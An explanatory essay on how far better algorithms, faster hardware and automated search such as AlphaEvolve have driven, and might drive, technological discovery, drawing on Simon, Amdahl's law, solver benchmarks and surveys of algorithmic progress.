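# Better Algorithms and Human Thinking as Sources of Technological Discovery

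## What counts as a speedup, a well-defined problem and a discovery

Researchers and forecasters disagree about how artificial intelligence (AI) would speed up the discovery of new technology. Some expect the largest gains to come from better algorithms (step-by-step procedures) for engineering problems that people can state precisely, such as making software run with less computation or laying out a computer chip. Others think the hard part of discovery happens before and around such problems, for example in noticing that a question is worth asking, and that automating the rest would not speed up this part.

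Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has predicted a "compressed 21st century" in which decades of scientific progress take only years. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, replied that current AI would more likely produce "a country of yes-men on servers", as VentureBeat reported. Relatedly, Felin and Holweg (2024) argue in *Theory Is All You Need* that AI's prediction from data differs from human reasoning from theories.

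*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, gives a more specific version of the optimistic view, in which AI automates software research first, chip technology second and the building of chip factories last. Software comes first because the work is entirely virtual, AI companies can collect data on their own staff doing it, and training a new model takes about three months, while building a new factory takes years. Chip research is also mostly virtual, but much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice, and hardware experiments have to be run in the physical world.

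It's hard to settle this with the latest results. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where experts discussed how far AI could automate AI research. Those with strong views fell into a fast camp and a slow camp, and each camp could fit awkward evidence to its view. If the share of automated tasks grows, the fast camp sees acceleration, while the slow camp can reply that these tasks were the easiest to specify and check.

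The dispute combines three questions. The first is how much of past progress came from better algorithms rather than faster machines. The second is whether better algorithms are found by people, by programs that try many variants, or by the two together. The third is which parts of research would still need people if machines found the algorithms. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. For example, someone could believe that algorithms account for most past gains and that people will go on inventing them. Someone else could believe that machines will soon find nearly all new algorithms, but that medicine will hardly speed up because clinical trials will take just as long.

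Comparing algorithms with human thinking is also slightly odd, because human thinking is one way of finding algorithms. People invented nearly all the algorithms of the past, and even in Forethought's picture of AI development, human work drives the progress at first and AI systems take over later. A large historical contribution from algorithms is therefore, if anything, a record of what human thinkers achieved. It is evidence that better procedures can be worth a lot, but we can't infer from it whether machines will find the next ones.

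### Algorithms, heuristic search and evaluators

An algorithm is a list of steps precise enough for a person or a machine to follow without further judgement. Someone with ten errands in town wants the shortest round trip from home. The simplest algorithm is to list all 3,628,800 possible orders, add up the distances for each and keep the shortest.

A better algorithm works up from small groups. For every group of errands and every possible last stop, it records the shortest way to do that group and finish there, and it builds longer trips only from those records. This takes roughly 23,000 small sums and gives exactly the same answer. Getting the same result with less computation, or a better result with the same computation, through a better procedure is algorithmic progress. (People who study AI use the phrase more loosely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes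 a fall in the computation needed to train a system to a given level, through better algorithms or better data, and concedes that "algorithmic progress" is a bit of a misnomer for it.)

With forty errands, even the better method needs hundreds of trillions of sums. A sensible person would instead plan a route by always going to the nearest remaining stop, then try swapping pairs of stops and keep any swap that shortens the trip. Using rules of thumb like these is called heuristic search. It examines only the routes the rules suggest, and it usually finds a good route but doesn't guarantee the best one.

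An automatic evaluator is a program that scores a proposed solution without human judgement. For a route between errands, it adds up the distances. This lets a computer try thousands of routes a second without supervision, but errors can go unnoticed. If the score leaves out opening hours, the shortest route may reach the bank after it closes. The evaluator also does not help decide which errands are worth doing on a Saturday.

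### Well-defined and ill-defined problems

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote about the difference between ordering the errands and choosing them in his classic paper *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973). He called problems "well structured" or "ill structured". Walter Reitman had earlier used "ill defined", and the terms are interchangeable. A problem is well-defined if someone has fixed the goal, the permitted moves and the test of success before the search begins. It is ill-defined if the solver must work out any of these along the way.

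Simon's own list of requirements is stricter than that summary:

- There is a definite criterion for judging any proposed solution, and a mechanizable way to apply it (an automatic evaluator, in other words).
- The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between.
- The solver can represent the moves from one state to another.
- The solver can represent any knowledge it might pick up about the problem.
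- If the problem involves acting on the outside world, the representation matches the laws of nature with complete accuracy.
- All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation.

Chip design contains problems of both sorts. An engineer must place blocks, such as memories and arithmetic units, inside the chip's outline so that none overlap and the wires between them are short. This is another form of the errands problem, because the possible positions and the rule against overlap are clear, and a program can add up the length of the wire. The company must also decide which chip to build. That depends on who will buy it, what software those customers will run in three years, how much power the chip may draw, and whether customers would prefer a cheaper one. Nobody can give the engineer a complete list of options for this decision or a program that scores them.

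The closest case in Simon's paper is the design of a battleship. He quotes a 1923 account in which the British Admiralty's senior officers set out the speed, range, guns and armour they would like. Specialists in areas such as engines, ordnance and torpedoes then each design their own part. Late in the process the requirements turn out to conflict, and round-table conferences are held to decide what to give up. Some fourteen departments take part in the final settlement. Simon observes that each department's task looks fairly well-defined, but that the process as a whole meets none of his requirements for a well-defined problem.

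Simon argued that no real boundary separates well-defined problems from the rest, so they can't be neatly divided between machines and people. One of his examples was chess. "The best move" has an exact meaning in principle, but no computer can work it out in practice, so a chess program maximizes an approximate score, and the move with the highest score may still lose the game. The chip blocks are similar, because a person chose wire length as a stand-in for how well the finished chip will run. Simon thought it only a small exaggeration to say that there are no well-defined problems, "only ISPs [ill structured problems] that have been formalized for problem solvers."

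If that is right, perhaps the real work is in formalizing the problem. Simon granted that much of the effort goes there, but he and his collaborator Allen Newell argued that not all of it does. If it did, a person given several tasks of the same kind in a row would find only the first a problem, since the formalizing would be done by the second, yet the later ones can plainly still be hard.

Simon explains how people solve ill-defined problems with the example of an architect designing a house. The architect starts with a budget and a rough idea of the client's needs. Thinking about the heating brings to mind the choice of fuels, the temperature to maintain and the coldest weather to expect, so for a while the architect has a small, well-defined problem. Then something else comes to mind and the problem changes. Simon modelled this as a problem solver whose work is repeatedly interrupted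 by new goals, constraints and options from a large memory. A machine could have both parts, so he saw no reason to think that AI would need a mechanism not yet known. Some forty years later, the psychologist Stephen Reed broadly supported the paper, but added that the same principles apply differently as problems become less structured.

This is a sketch of how such a machine could work, and Simon acknowledged that people then had little experience with memories of that size. The architect example also has a gap, because the heating requirement was already in the architect's memory or a handbook and only had to be retrieved. It is less clear what the memory would supply for a problem nobody has posed before.

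### How much a faster part speeds up the whole

A speedup is the old time for a task divided by the new time. The number means little until one knows whether the task is a single component or a whole process, and the standard way to get from one to the other is Amdahl's law:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the old time spent on the part that gets faster, and s is the speedup of that part. If the old total time is 1, the untouched part still takes 1 − p and the improved part now takes p / s. The new total time is the sum of these, and the overall speedup is the old time divided by the new time.

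Suppose half of a project's time goes into work that becomes 100 times faster. The new time is 0.5 + 0.005 = 0.505, and the whole project is only about 1.98 times faster. Making that half faster still hardly matters. If it took no time at all the project would be exactly twice as fast, since the ceiling is 1 / (1 − p). The same arithmetic for other shares:

| Share of old time that gets faster | Overall speedup if that part is 10 times faster | If it is 100 times faster | If it takes no time |
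| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.17 | 50.3 | 100 |

The law is named after Gene Amdahl (1967), a computer designer then at IBM, who was arguing against the fashion for building computers from many processors working in parallel. His paper contains no equations. He observed that about 40% of the instructions computers executed were housekeeping, moving data around, and that this work seemed to require doing one step after another. Unless the housekeeping was reduced, extra processors could make a computer at most 2.5 times faster. Amdahl thought a specialized machine might halve the housekeeping but was unlikely to cut it to a third, so he put the limit at five to seven times.

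People now apply the same reasoning to research and industry. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, the engineer Duraisamy (2025) supposes that AI could address perhaps 30% of what holds up commercial aviation, and that prototypes, physical tests, regulators and fleet replacement make up much of the rest. Even perfect AI would then give a speedup of about 1.4. The 30% is a guess, and Duraisamy calls the analysis simplistic, but a tenfold speedup would need the share to be at least 90%. Blekhman makes the same point about biology in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, listing legal agreements between universities, approvals for access to genomic data, hiring, visas and peer review. Steps like these are bottlenecks because they have not become faster and so limit the speed of the whole.

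The formula is simple arithmetic, and the arguments are about what goes into it. It assumes that the steps follow one another and that the task stays the same, but often the task grows. In a note to a 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, Justin Rattner of Intel noted that the sequential share can become negligible on scaled-up problems, which makes large numbers of processors very efficient. Bottlenecks also change. Amdahl himself remarked that engineers had overcome each previous obstacle, though it was hard to foresee how they would overcome the next.

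The experts at the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe disagreed along these lines. One view was that AI will keep taking over more of the work until no bottleneck remains. Another was that Amdahl's law holds and some tasks, such as devising whole new research programmes, will stay slow. A third, the "expanding pie" view, was that progress may be very fast but will keep requiring new kinds of human contribution. Economists include the strength of bottlenecks in formal models, as Jones (2025) does in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*.

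### Solutions, problems and explanations

"Discovery" can mean at least three things. The first is solving a problem that someone has already posed, as when an engineer finds a better placement for the blocks on a chip. The second is finding a problem, which means seeing that something is worth asking or building. The third is explaining why a phenomenon happens.

Wolf argues that the crucial skill in science is to ask the right questions and to challenge even what one has learned. He gives the example of Copernicus, who went against all the knowledge of his day. In an interview with Fortune (2025), he called asking the question the hard part. Whether or not he is right, a speedup is hard to define for a newly found problem, because nobody was working on it before and there is no earlier solution time to compare with the new one.

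Researchers can also find a solution without being able to explain why it works. In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, Krenn and Champion (2026) imagine an oracle that correctly predicts every particle experiment and every chemical reaction. They write that it would transform technology, but scientists would still want to know how it arrived at its predictions. They also describe a real case, in which Krenn and two physicists used AI algorithms to design gravitational-wave detectors, which pick up tiny ripples in space from events such as colliding stars. The search produced more than a dozen designs that are, at least in theory, more sensitive than the ones people had devised. The researchers could check the designs by calculation, but after half a year of study they still could not say why the designs worked.

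Krenn and Champion borrow a definition of understanding from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, who say that scientists understand a phenomenon when they have a theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognize without doing the exact calculation. This reasonably describes what a good physicist can do, but it is difficult to turn into a program. Krenn and Champion recast it as a test of whether one party can teach the idea to another, and they admit that the test doesn't scale. A computer can score a detector's sensitivity, but nobody yet has an automatic evaluator for explanations.

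## Past gains from better algorithms compared with gains from hardware

People who expect a great deal from better algorithms can point to past gains, and their best-known example is a production planning problem. A manufacturer has to decide how much of each product to make, at which plant and in which week, without running out of machines, materials or staff. If costs and resource use are proportional to the quantity made, the problem is a linear program. Software called a solver looks for the cheapest plan that stays within the limits.

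Martin Grötschel, an optimization researcher in Berlin, observed that one planning model would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988, but took about a minute with those of 2003. He attributed a factor of about 1,000 of this roughly 43-million-fold speedup to faster processors and a factor of about 43,000 to better algorithms. PCAST, a group of scientists who advise the US president, made the example famous in its 2010 report *Designing a Digital Future*, which claimed that gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from processor speed. In *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, Sherry and Thompson quote the example and object that a single case can't support this broader claim.

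*Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2017) gives timings for what appears to be the same model, with 401,640 constraints and about 1.6 million variables. Bixby, who co-founded two companies that sell solvers, CPLEX and Gurobi, ran the 1988 version of CPLEX on a processor from the early 2000s, and it took 29.8 days. On the same processor, the 1997 version took 1.5 hours and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, about 43,500 times faster than the 1988 version. The factor for algorithms was therefore measured. The 82 years is a calculated figure, which seems to be the 29.8 days multiplied by 1,000 as an estimate of how much slower computers were in 1988.

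The famous model is still only one example, and it makes the gains from algorithms look larger than they usually are. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) reviews earlier studies, including Bixby's work on linear programs from 1987 to 2001. Bixby concluded that machines and algorithms had each become about 1,000 times faster, which is a much more even split. Large models also tend to gain more. Between 1997 and 2001 the average linear program sped up by a factor of 2.3, but the speedup was over 20 for models with more than 500,000 constraints, and the famous model is nearly that large.

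Koch and colleagues then measured progress over the next two decades themselves. They ran three solvers from around 2001 and five from around 2020 on the same modern computer, and kept the best time from each generation for each problem. To measure hardware separately, they ran the old code on both a Pentium III and the modern computer. Hardware had become about 20 times faster. Algorithms had become about 9 times faster for linear programs and about 50 times faster, or about 22% a year, for mixed-integer programs, in which some variables must be whole numbers, such as the number of warehouses to open. The new solvers could use up to eight processor cores while most of the old code used one, so part of the measured algorithmic gain came from hardware.

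These averages cover only the problems that the old solvers could finish within a day. In a standard collection of 240 mixed-integer problems, the old solvers failed to finish 149 within that time, and the new solvers took an average of 104 seconds on those. The speedup for the whole collection depends on how one chooses to count the failures. If each failure counts as taking the time limit, the speedup is a factor of 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a one-day limit. If each counts as taking a hundred times the one-day limit, the speedup is a factor of 8,125.

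A similar choice probably explains why two figures for CPLEX's speedup differ so much. Bixby reports that CPLEX became 29,530 times faster on mixed-integer programs between 1991 and 2008, a figure that is apparently the product of the gains from each version to the next. Koch and colleagues cite a study by Andrea Lodi that compared the 1991 and 2007 versions directly, on what looks like the same set of models, and found an average speedup of 67.9. The 1991 version solved only 15% of those models within the time limit of 30,000 seconds, and a direct comparison doesn't show how much longer it would have needed for the rest.

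The ratios also leave out what Koch and colleagues regard as the largest progress, solving problems that nobody could solve before. They write that this first step almost always comes from better algorithms. Hardware and algorithms then both contribute until the problem is easy, and after that only hardware helps. Bixby describes an example, a weekly schedule for a company's production, trucks and deliveries. At first the solver could not find a good plan for the full problem, so the modellers asked the company's schedulers how they worked. The schedulers first decided what to produce. The modellers imitated that decision with rules of thumb and left the rest to the solver. Newer solvers handle the full problem in about 100 seconds and give plans that are 20% better. Better algorithms made the rules taken from the schedulers unnecessary, though people had still written down the goal and the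 limits.

### A survey of 113 algorithm families

*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) examines many cases instead of relying on one. Sherry and Thompson used 57 textbooks, roughly one for each decade since the 1960s in each of 11 areas of computer science, to list the problems that the textbook authors thought important enough to discuss. They then used more than 1,137 research papers to trace how people had solved each problem, and identified 113 algorithm families. One family, with 18 algorithms, sorts a list by comparing its items. The average family has eight algorithms, but only one or two of them improved on the first by the survey's measure.

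An algorithm counts as an improvement if it lowers the family's worst-case complexity. Complexity describes how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, n, and "worst-case" means that the limit holds even for the most awkward input of that size. The class matters far more than it might seem. For a computer that does a billion steps a second, the times come out roughly as follows:

| Number of steps | Time for 1,000 items | Time for 1 million items |
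| --- | --- | --- |
| n | 1 millionth of a second | 1 thousandth of a second |
| n log n | 10 millionths of a second | 0.02 seconds |
| n² | 1 thousandth of a second | 17 minutes |
| n³ | 1 second | 32 years |
| 2ⁿ | far longer than the age of the universe | longer still |

One family in the survey improved through most of the growth rates in this table in five years. Suppose a shop has a list of its daily profits and losses and wants to find the run of consecutive days with the highest total. In 1977 Ulf Grenander proposed trying every possible first day with every possible last day and adding up the days between, which takes about n³ steps. He soon reduced this to n², and Michael Shamos reached n log n. In 1982 Jay Kadane found a method that reads the list only once. It keeps a running total, remembers the highest value so far, and resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative,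 since including a net loss would only lower the total of the days that follow. For a million days, the time on the computer in the table falls from 32 years to a thousandth of a second.

Sherry and Thompson turned each family's history into an average yearly gain and compared it with a standard benchmark of processor speed from 1978 to 2017. Their earlier draft puts the hardware gain at about 50,000-fold since 1978, or roughly 32% a year. They made the comparison at three problem sizes:

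| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Yearly gain of the median family |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

The median family therefore lagged behind hardware at all three sizes and would overtake it only at about a trillion items. Gains varied widely between families. Fourteen percent gained more than 1,000% a year, but just under half had little or no improvement even on large problems, because the first algorithm was already the best possible, the problem is still intractable, or few people had worked on it.

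Those very high rates come from families that went from exponential growth (such as 2ⁿ) to polynomial growth (such as n² or n³). *How quickly do algorithms improve?* (Gordon, 2021), an MIT article about the survey, compares an exponential problem to guessing the combination of a lock. A lock with one ten-digit dial has ten combinations, and a lock with four has 10,000, all of which a patient thief could try. A computer a million times faster could cover only six more dials, so it would still be useless against a lock with fifty. A method that avoids trying every combination helps more than any likely improvement in hardware.

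Algorithmic progress is hard to extrapolate. Hardware improved fairly smoothly, but algorithms improved in rare, large steps, many of which are now old. In the 1970s researchers discovered 23 new algorithm families and improved 34% of the ones already known. Both rates fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson aren't sure why. Some algorithms had reached their mathematical limit, the easier discoveries may have run out, and researchers may have moved to approximate methods. But the slowdown in exact algorithms could also have caused that move, rather than resulted from it.

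### Gains on paper and gains in practice

One worry about the survey is that complexity ignores constant factors. An algorithm that takes 5n steps and one that takes 5,000n steps are in the same class, so a new algorithm could be in a better class and still be slower on any real problem. Some fast methods for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers) have this defect, and to Sherry and Thompson's knowledge nobody has ever implemented them. To see how common the problem is, they counted the actual steps in the first and last algorithms of each family, often by reconstructing them from the original descriptions. They could do this for 65% of the families, and the gains were almost the same as when constants were ignored. The problem therefore doesn't seem to be typical, though it may be worse in the remaining 35%, since complicated algorithms are harder to count and may also have larger constants.

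The survey's exclusions matter more. It covers only exact algorithms, which guarantee the right answer, and leaves out approximate methods, savings in memory, and ways of spreading the same work over several processors. It also gives no credit for replacing one exponential-time method with a faster one. With a thousand errands, for example, neither of the exact methods for planning the round trip would finish in a practical amount of time, so Sherry and Thompson would count the gain from the better one as zero. This exclusion matters more for mixed-integer programming, where every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. The survey would therefore not count the fifty-fold gain that Koch and colleagues measured.

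Other choices push the figures up. Each family starts with its first algorithm, often a brute-force method, so a high rate of improvement may partly mean that the first attempt was poor. In the shop example, all the progress came within five years of the first attempt. In another family, which concerns arranging a list so that the most common searches are quick, Donald Knuth replaced an exponential method with an n³ one in 1971, and T. C. Hu and Alan Tucker reached n log n in the same year.

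There is also a gap between the best published algorithms and the ones people run. In the essay *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*, a programmer recalls a translation tool that checked 900 million pairs of French and English words against each of 100,000 pairs of sentences. Reordering the loops so that the tool looked only at words that occurred together cut about 90 trillion steps to 10 million. The change needed no new mathematics. The author chose unusually dramatic cases, and a few anecdotes don't show how much waste there is in ordinary software. But if cases like this are common, a machine could produce large speedups using only what computer scientists already know.

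### Where compute seems to explain most of the progress

Many computing tasks, such as playing chess and forecasting the weather, have no exact answer to reach, so performance can always improve. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) studied how closely performance had followed the amount of compute in five such areas. They concluded that compute explains between 49% and 94% of the variation in performance. The last column below gives a stricter version of this test.

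| Area | Gain from ten times the compute | Variation that compute explains | The same, using only changes between successive observations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | 242 rating points | 88% | 3% |
| Go | 246 rating points | 49% | 24% |
| Weather, 3 days ahead | error falls by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 94% | 37% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 95% |
| Oil drilling at BP | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 18% |

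A player with a lead of about 240 rating points can expect to take about 80% of the points in a match. In every area, each tenfold increase in compute added a roughly fixed amount to performance, so steady progress has required exponentially growing compute.

These percentages measure how well a straight line through compute fits the record of performance. If algorithms improved over the same decades in which computers got faster, the fit attributes both gains to compute, so the percentages don't contradict the story about the planning model as clearly as they seem to. Thompson and colleagues partly concede this when they write that "computing power (and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it)" accounts for half or more of the improvement.

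The last column addresses the problem by testing whether performance jumped when compute jumped. Most of the percentages are much lower there, and the one for chess is close to zero. For weather forecasts of four days or more, the effect is no longer statistically significant. Thompson and colleagues reply that the test is harsh, because programmers may need years to make full use of a new machine. This defence is reasonable, but it also implies that some of the gain depends on the programmers' work in those years.

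Protein folding is the exception, with 95%, but that figure comes from four changes among five programs. Thompson and colleagues checked about 200 papers but could find the compute for only those five programs, which include both versions of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. A better test is to give the same program more compute. The team behind Rosetta@home, which uses volunteers' computers to predict protein structures, ran this test. On the hardest proteins, ten times the compute improved the score by 3% according to the paper's text, but by what looks like only 0.3 points out of 100 in its regression table. Either figure is well below the 6.7 points from the comparison across different programs, so new methods probably account for much of that difference.

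For chess, the measure of compute is the number of positions a program examines per second, which rises with more efficient code as well as with faster chips. Thompson and colleagues also mention a test by someone who, much like Bixby, paired software and hardware from different eras. It suggests that a modern chess program on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at world-champion level, several years before IBM's Deep Blue did so by examining 200 million positions a second. Old chess programs also play much better on modern hardware.

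Compute still matters. The US weather service tests whether running the same calculation for longer improves a forecast, and it uses the results to justify buying larger computers. But it seems doubtful that anyone can divide the progress into a share for compute and a share for algorithms. In Go, a method that looks further ahead and a machine that can carry it out are each of little use without the other. Koch and colleagues also say of their solvers that the two sources "cannot be easily separated."

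### Whether faster hardware leads to better algorithms

The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that better hardware drives gains in algorithms. He was struck by evidence that algorithms and hardware had improved at roughly the same rate in several areas, even though huge companies make the chips and scattered individuals devise most of the algorithms. His favoured explanation was that there may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, but people can explore most of them only when computers become fast enough. He later added that people might already know better algorithms that aren't worth using on small machines. If algorithmic gains depend on hardware, he argued, huge gains from algorithms that improve themselves are less likely.

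Sherry and Thompson's results weaken the coincidence Hanson set out to explain, that algorithms and hardware improve at similar rates. Half of the algorithm families hardly improved, while 14% gained over 1,000% a year, so there is no typical rate for algorithms that could match the rate for hardware. The areas Hanson had figures for may have been ones where both happened to do well.

His later addition has better support. Bigger computers can hold bigger problems, and better algorithms help most on big problems. For finding the nearest match to an item in a collection, Sherry and Thompson calculate that better algorithms have so far brought a 15-fold gain with a hundred items and about a 4-million-fold gain with a hundred million.

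The history of mixed-integer programming is more ambiguous. Ralph Gomory published algorithms in the late 1950s that use cutting planes, which are extra constraints that rule out fractional answers without losing any whole-number ones. Other researchers extended the idea in the 1970s and 1980s. Bixby says that commercial solvers kept to an older approach until 1998, when a new version of CPLEX incorporated this backlog of theory and became much faster. The ideas may have needed the computers of the 1990s, or perhaps no company had bothered to try them all together.

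Hanson drew a testable prediction from his main explanation. Single processors were no longer speeding up as they once had, but chips were gaining more parallel cores, so he expected progress to slow for algorithms that run one step at a time and to continue for parallel ones. Linear programming partly fits this prediction. Bixby said in 2017 that its algorithms had improved little since 2004, and Koch and colleagues credit some of the later gains to parallel methods.

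Mixed-integer programming fits the prediction badly. Koch and colleagues write that further speedup from hardware "has gone mostly stale", while solvers still improve with every release. Bixby's figures for Gurobi show a 43-fold gain from software alone between 2009 and 2017. The part of the prediction about parallelism also fits poorly. A solver searches a branching tree of partial solutions, and most of the new ideas make the tree smaller. Extra cores help mainly by letting the solver examine more branches at once, so they help less as the algorithms improve. Koch and colleagues add that hardware and algorithms used to reinforce each other more than they do now.

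Hanson's explanation also has trouble accounting for the slowdown since the 1970s in Sherry and Thompson's survey, since hardware kept improving quickly for decades afterwards. But this may not be a fair test, because a mathematician can prove with pencil and paper that an algorithm has a better worst case, so faster computers should matter least for such discoveries. His explanation is more plausible where people have to learn by experiment, as in training AI models, where trying out an idea can take a lot of compute. On the evidence so far, faster hardware makes some better algorithms worth finding and others worth using, but algorithms have also improved without much help from it.

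### Improvement rates across all technologies

Hanson also considered a simpler explanation, that digital technologies improve quickly because people can reason about them formally. He doubted it because many digital technologies did not seem to be growing nearly as fast. This can be checked using estimates from *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020). The paper divides the US patent system into 1,757 domains, which cover about 97% of all patents, and estimates how fast performance improves per year in each. A domain is a group of inventions that do the same job using the same body of knowledge.

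The slowest domain is mechanical skin treatment (removing hair and wrinkles), which improves by 1.9% a year. At that rate, performance takes about 37 years to double. The fastest is network management for client-server applications, at 228.8% a year, so performance more than triples every year. Most of the fastest domains are software. The number of patents in a domain has little to do with how fast it improves, so the digital fields don't seem to lead merely because more people are patenting in them.

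On these estimates, the fastest-improving fields are therefore digital, but the estimates for software are probably the weakest. Researchers have reliable measurements of performance over time for only about 30 domains, which contain less than 15% of the patents. In those domains, technologies improve faster when their patents are more central in the network of citations between patents. Singh and colleagues used this relationship to infer the rates for all the other domains. They note that hardly anyone has measured long-run performance in software or clinical medicine. The highest rates in the survey are thus extrapolations from other kinds of technology, and some are hard to believe. At 228.8% a year, network management would become more than 100,000 times better in a decade, and it isn't clear what aspect of its performance could improve that much.

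Even if the ranking is right, software's fast rate of improvement doesn't show that algorithms improved quickly. Singh and colleagues say that their rates include spillovers from other technologies, and for software the largest spillover surely comes from improvements in the computers it runs on. A network program that handles ten times as many requests as it used to may have a better algorithm, or it may just be running on a newer machine.

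## Automated search for better algorithms and faster code

People devised nearly all of the algorithms described so far, but programs have begun to find new ones. DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) learned by trial and error to multiply matrices in fewer steps. The company's AlphaDev (2023) searched through sequences of processor instructions and found faster ways to sort very short lists. These methods were then added to a widely used C++ library.

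Both systems were specialized. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, can work on any problem for which someone can write an automatic evaluator. In this evolutionary coding agent, a language model rewrites programs, the evaluator scores them, and the model then rewrites the best ones.

### How AlphaEvolve works

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the method in detail. If someone used it to plan the round of errands, it would go like this:

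1. A person writes a starting program and an evaluator. The starting program has to run but can be crude, such as one that always goes to the nearest remaining stop. The person marks the blocks of code that the system may change. The evaluator runs the program on some test towns and gives shorter routes a higher score.
2. The system picks a program from its store to improve, and a few others as inspiration. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and any background that the person has supplied, such as instructions or research papers.
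3. A language model replies with an edit, in the form of a passage to find in the program and new code to put in its place. A fast model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) produces many ideas, and a stronger one (Gemini 2.0 Pro) produces fewer but better ones.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program. It can start with easy tests and go on to harder ones only if the program does well, so that bad ideas use little compute.
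5. The program goes into the store with its score, and the system returns to step 2. The store keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones, because a mediocre program may contain an idea that helps later.

The language model often proposes edits that don't work. This wastes some compute but does little other harm, because those edits get low scores.

Programmers have evolved programs in this way for decades, but they used to write the rules for changing a program by hand, and good rules are hard to design. FunSearch, DeepMind's system from 2023, used a language model to make the changes, but it could change only a single function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of attempts. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of attempts.

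Novikov and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to find out which ones matter. Results on matrix multiplication got worse when they used only a small language model, when they left background information out of the prompt, and when the model had to start from the original program every time instead of building on earlier successes. So the results depend on both the language model and the evolutionary search.

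People made each problem well-defined in Simon's sense by choosing the goal, writing the test and deciding which code could change. They also had to choose what to evolve, which for the errands could be a route, a program that builds a route, or a program that searches for good routes. Novikov and colleagues found that the best choice depends on the problem, and they suspect that programs that build the answer directly suit problems with very symmetric solutions. They say that tasks that need manual experiments are out of scope.

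### Multiplying matrices with fewer multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices. For two 2×2 matrices, the ordinary method takes eight multiplications, because each of the four entries in the answer is the sum of two products. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven. The top right entry, for example, is a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. Strassen's method instead calculates a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) and (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂, which add up to the same thing. Each of these products is also used to calculate another entry, and this kind of reuse saves one multiplication over the whole matrix.

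The entries can themselves be matrices, so the trick can be repeated. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 matrix of 2×2 blocks, and using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48. One multiplication in 49 is a saving of only 2%, but it recurs at every level. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has six levels, since 4⁶ = 4,096:

| Method | Multiplications for 4×4 | Multiplications for 4,096×4,096 |
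| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 64 | 68.7 billion |
| Strassen | 49 | 13.8 billion |
| AlphaEvolve | 48 | 12.2 billion |

The new method therefore saves about 12% of the multiplications compared with Strassen's, since (48/49)⁶ is about 0.88.

AlphaEvolve found this method indirectly, by evolving a program that searches for it. The researchers started with a standard numerical algorithm that makes many small adjustments to a candidate method until the errors vanish. The evaluator ran each new version of the program from several random starting points, then recorded the fewest multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number. The successful version resulted from 15 edits. Some added random noise so that the search would not get stuck, and one penalized numbers that were not close to a whole or half number, because numbers close to those values are easier to turn into an exact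 method.

The researchers also tried matrices of other sizes. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve matched the best known method for 38 of 54 sizes, improved on it for 14, and fell short for the other two. Most of these runs began with a simple program, but for some sizes the researchers got better results by adding their own ideas to it. The minimum number of multiplications is still unknown even for 4×4 matrices. *Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* (2026) gives the range as 34 to 48.

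AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method uses complex numbers (numbers that involve the square root of −1). It also works for matrices of ordinary numbers, but it gains little there at this size, because one complex multiplication takes at least three ordinary ones. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) removed this drawback within about a month, in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*. Any method of this kind can be rewritten in different coordinates without changing the number of multiplications. By studying the symmetries of AlphaEvolve's method, they found coordinates in which it needs only fractions.

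Novikov and colleagues call AlphaEvolve the first method to find a 48-multiplication algorithm for 4x4 complex matrices, and say the algorithm is the first improvement on Strassen's in this setting for 56 years. The claim to be first looks doubtful. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 multiplications*, point out that Igor Kaporin had announced a similar result in November 2024, six months before AlphaEvolve. Kaporin used nonlinear least squares, a conventional numerical technique. Other researchers have since shown that his algorithm, unlike AlphaEvolve's, can't be rewritten without complex numbers, so AlphaEvolve's turned out to be more useful.

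Some older methods also use fewer than 49 multiplications, as Novikov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. These methods rely on a × b being equal to b × a, which is true of numbers but not of matrices, so they can't be applied recursively to the blocks of a larger matrix.

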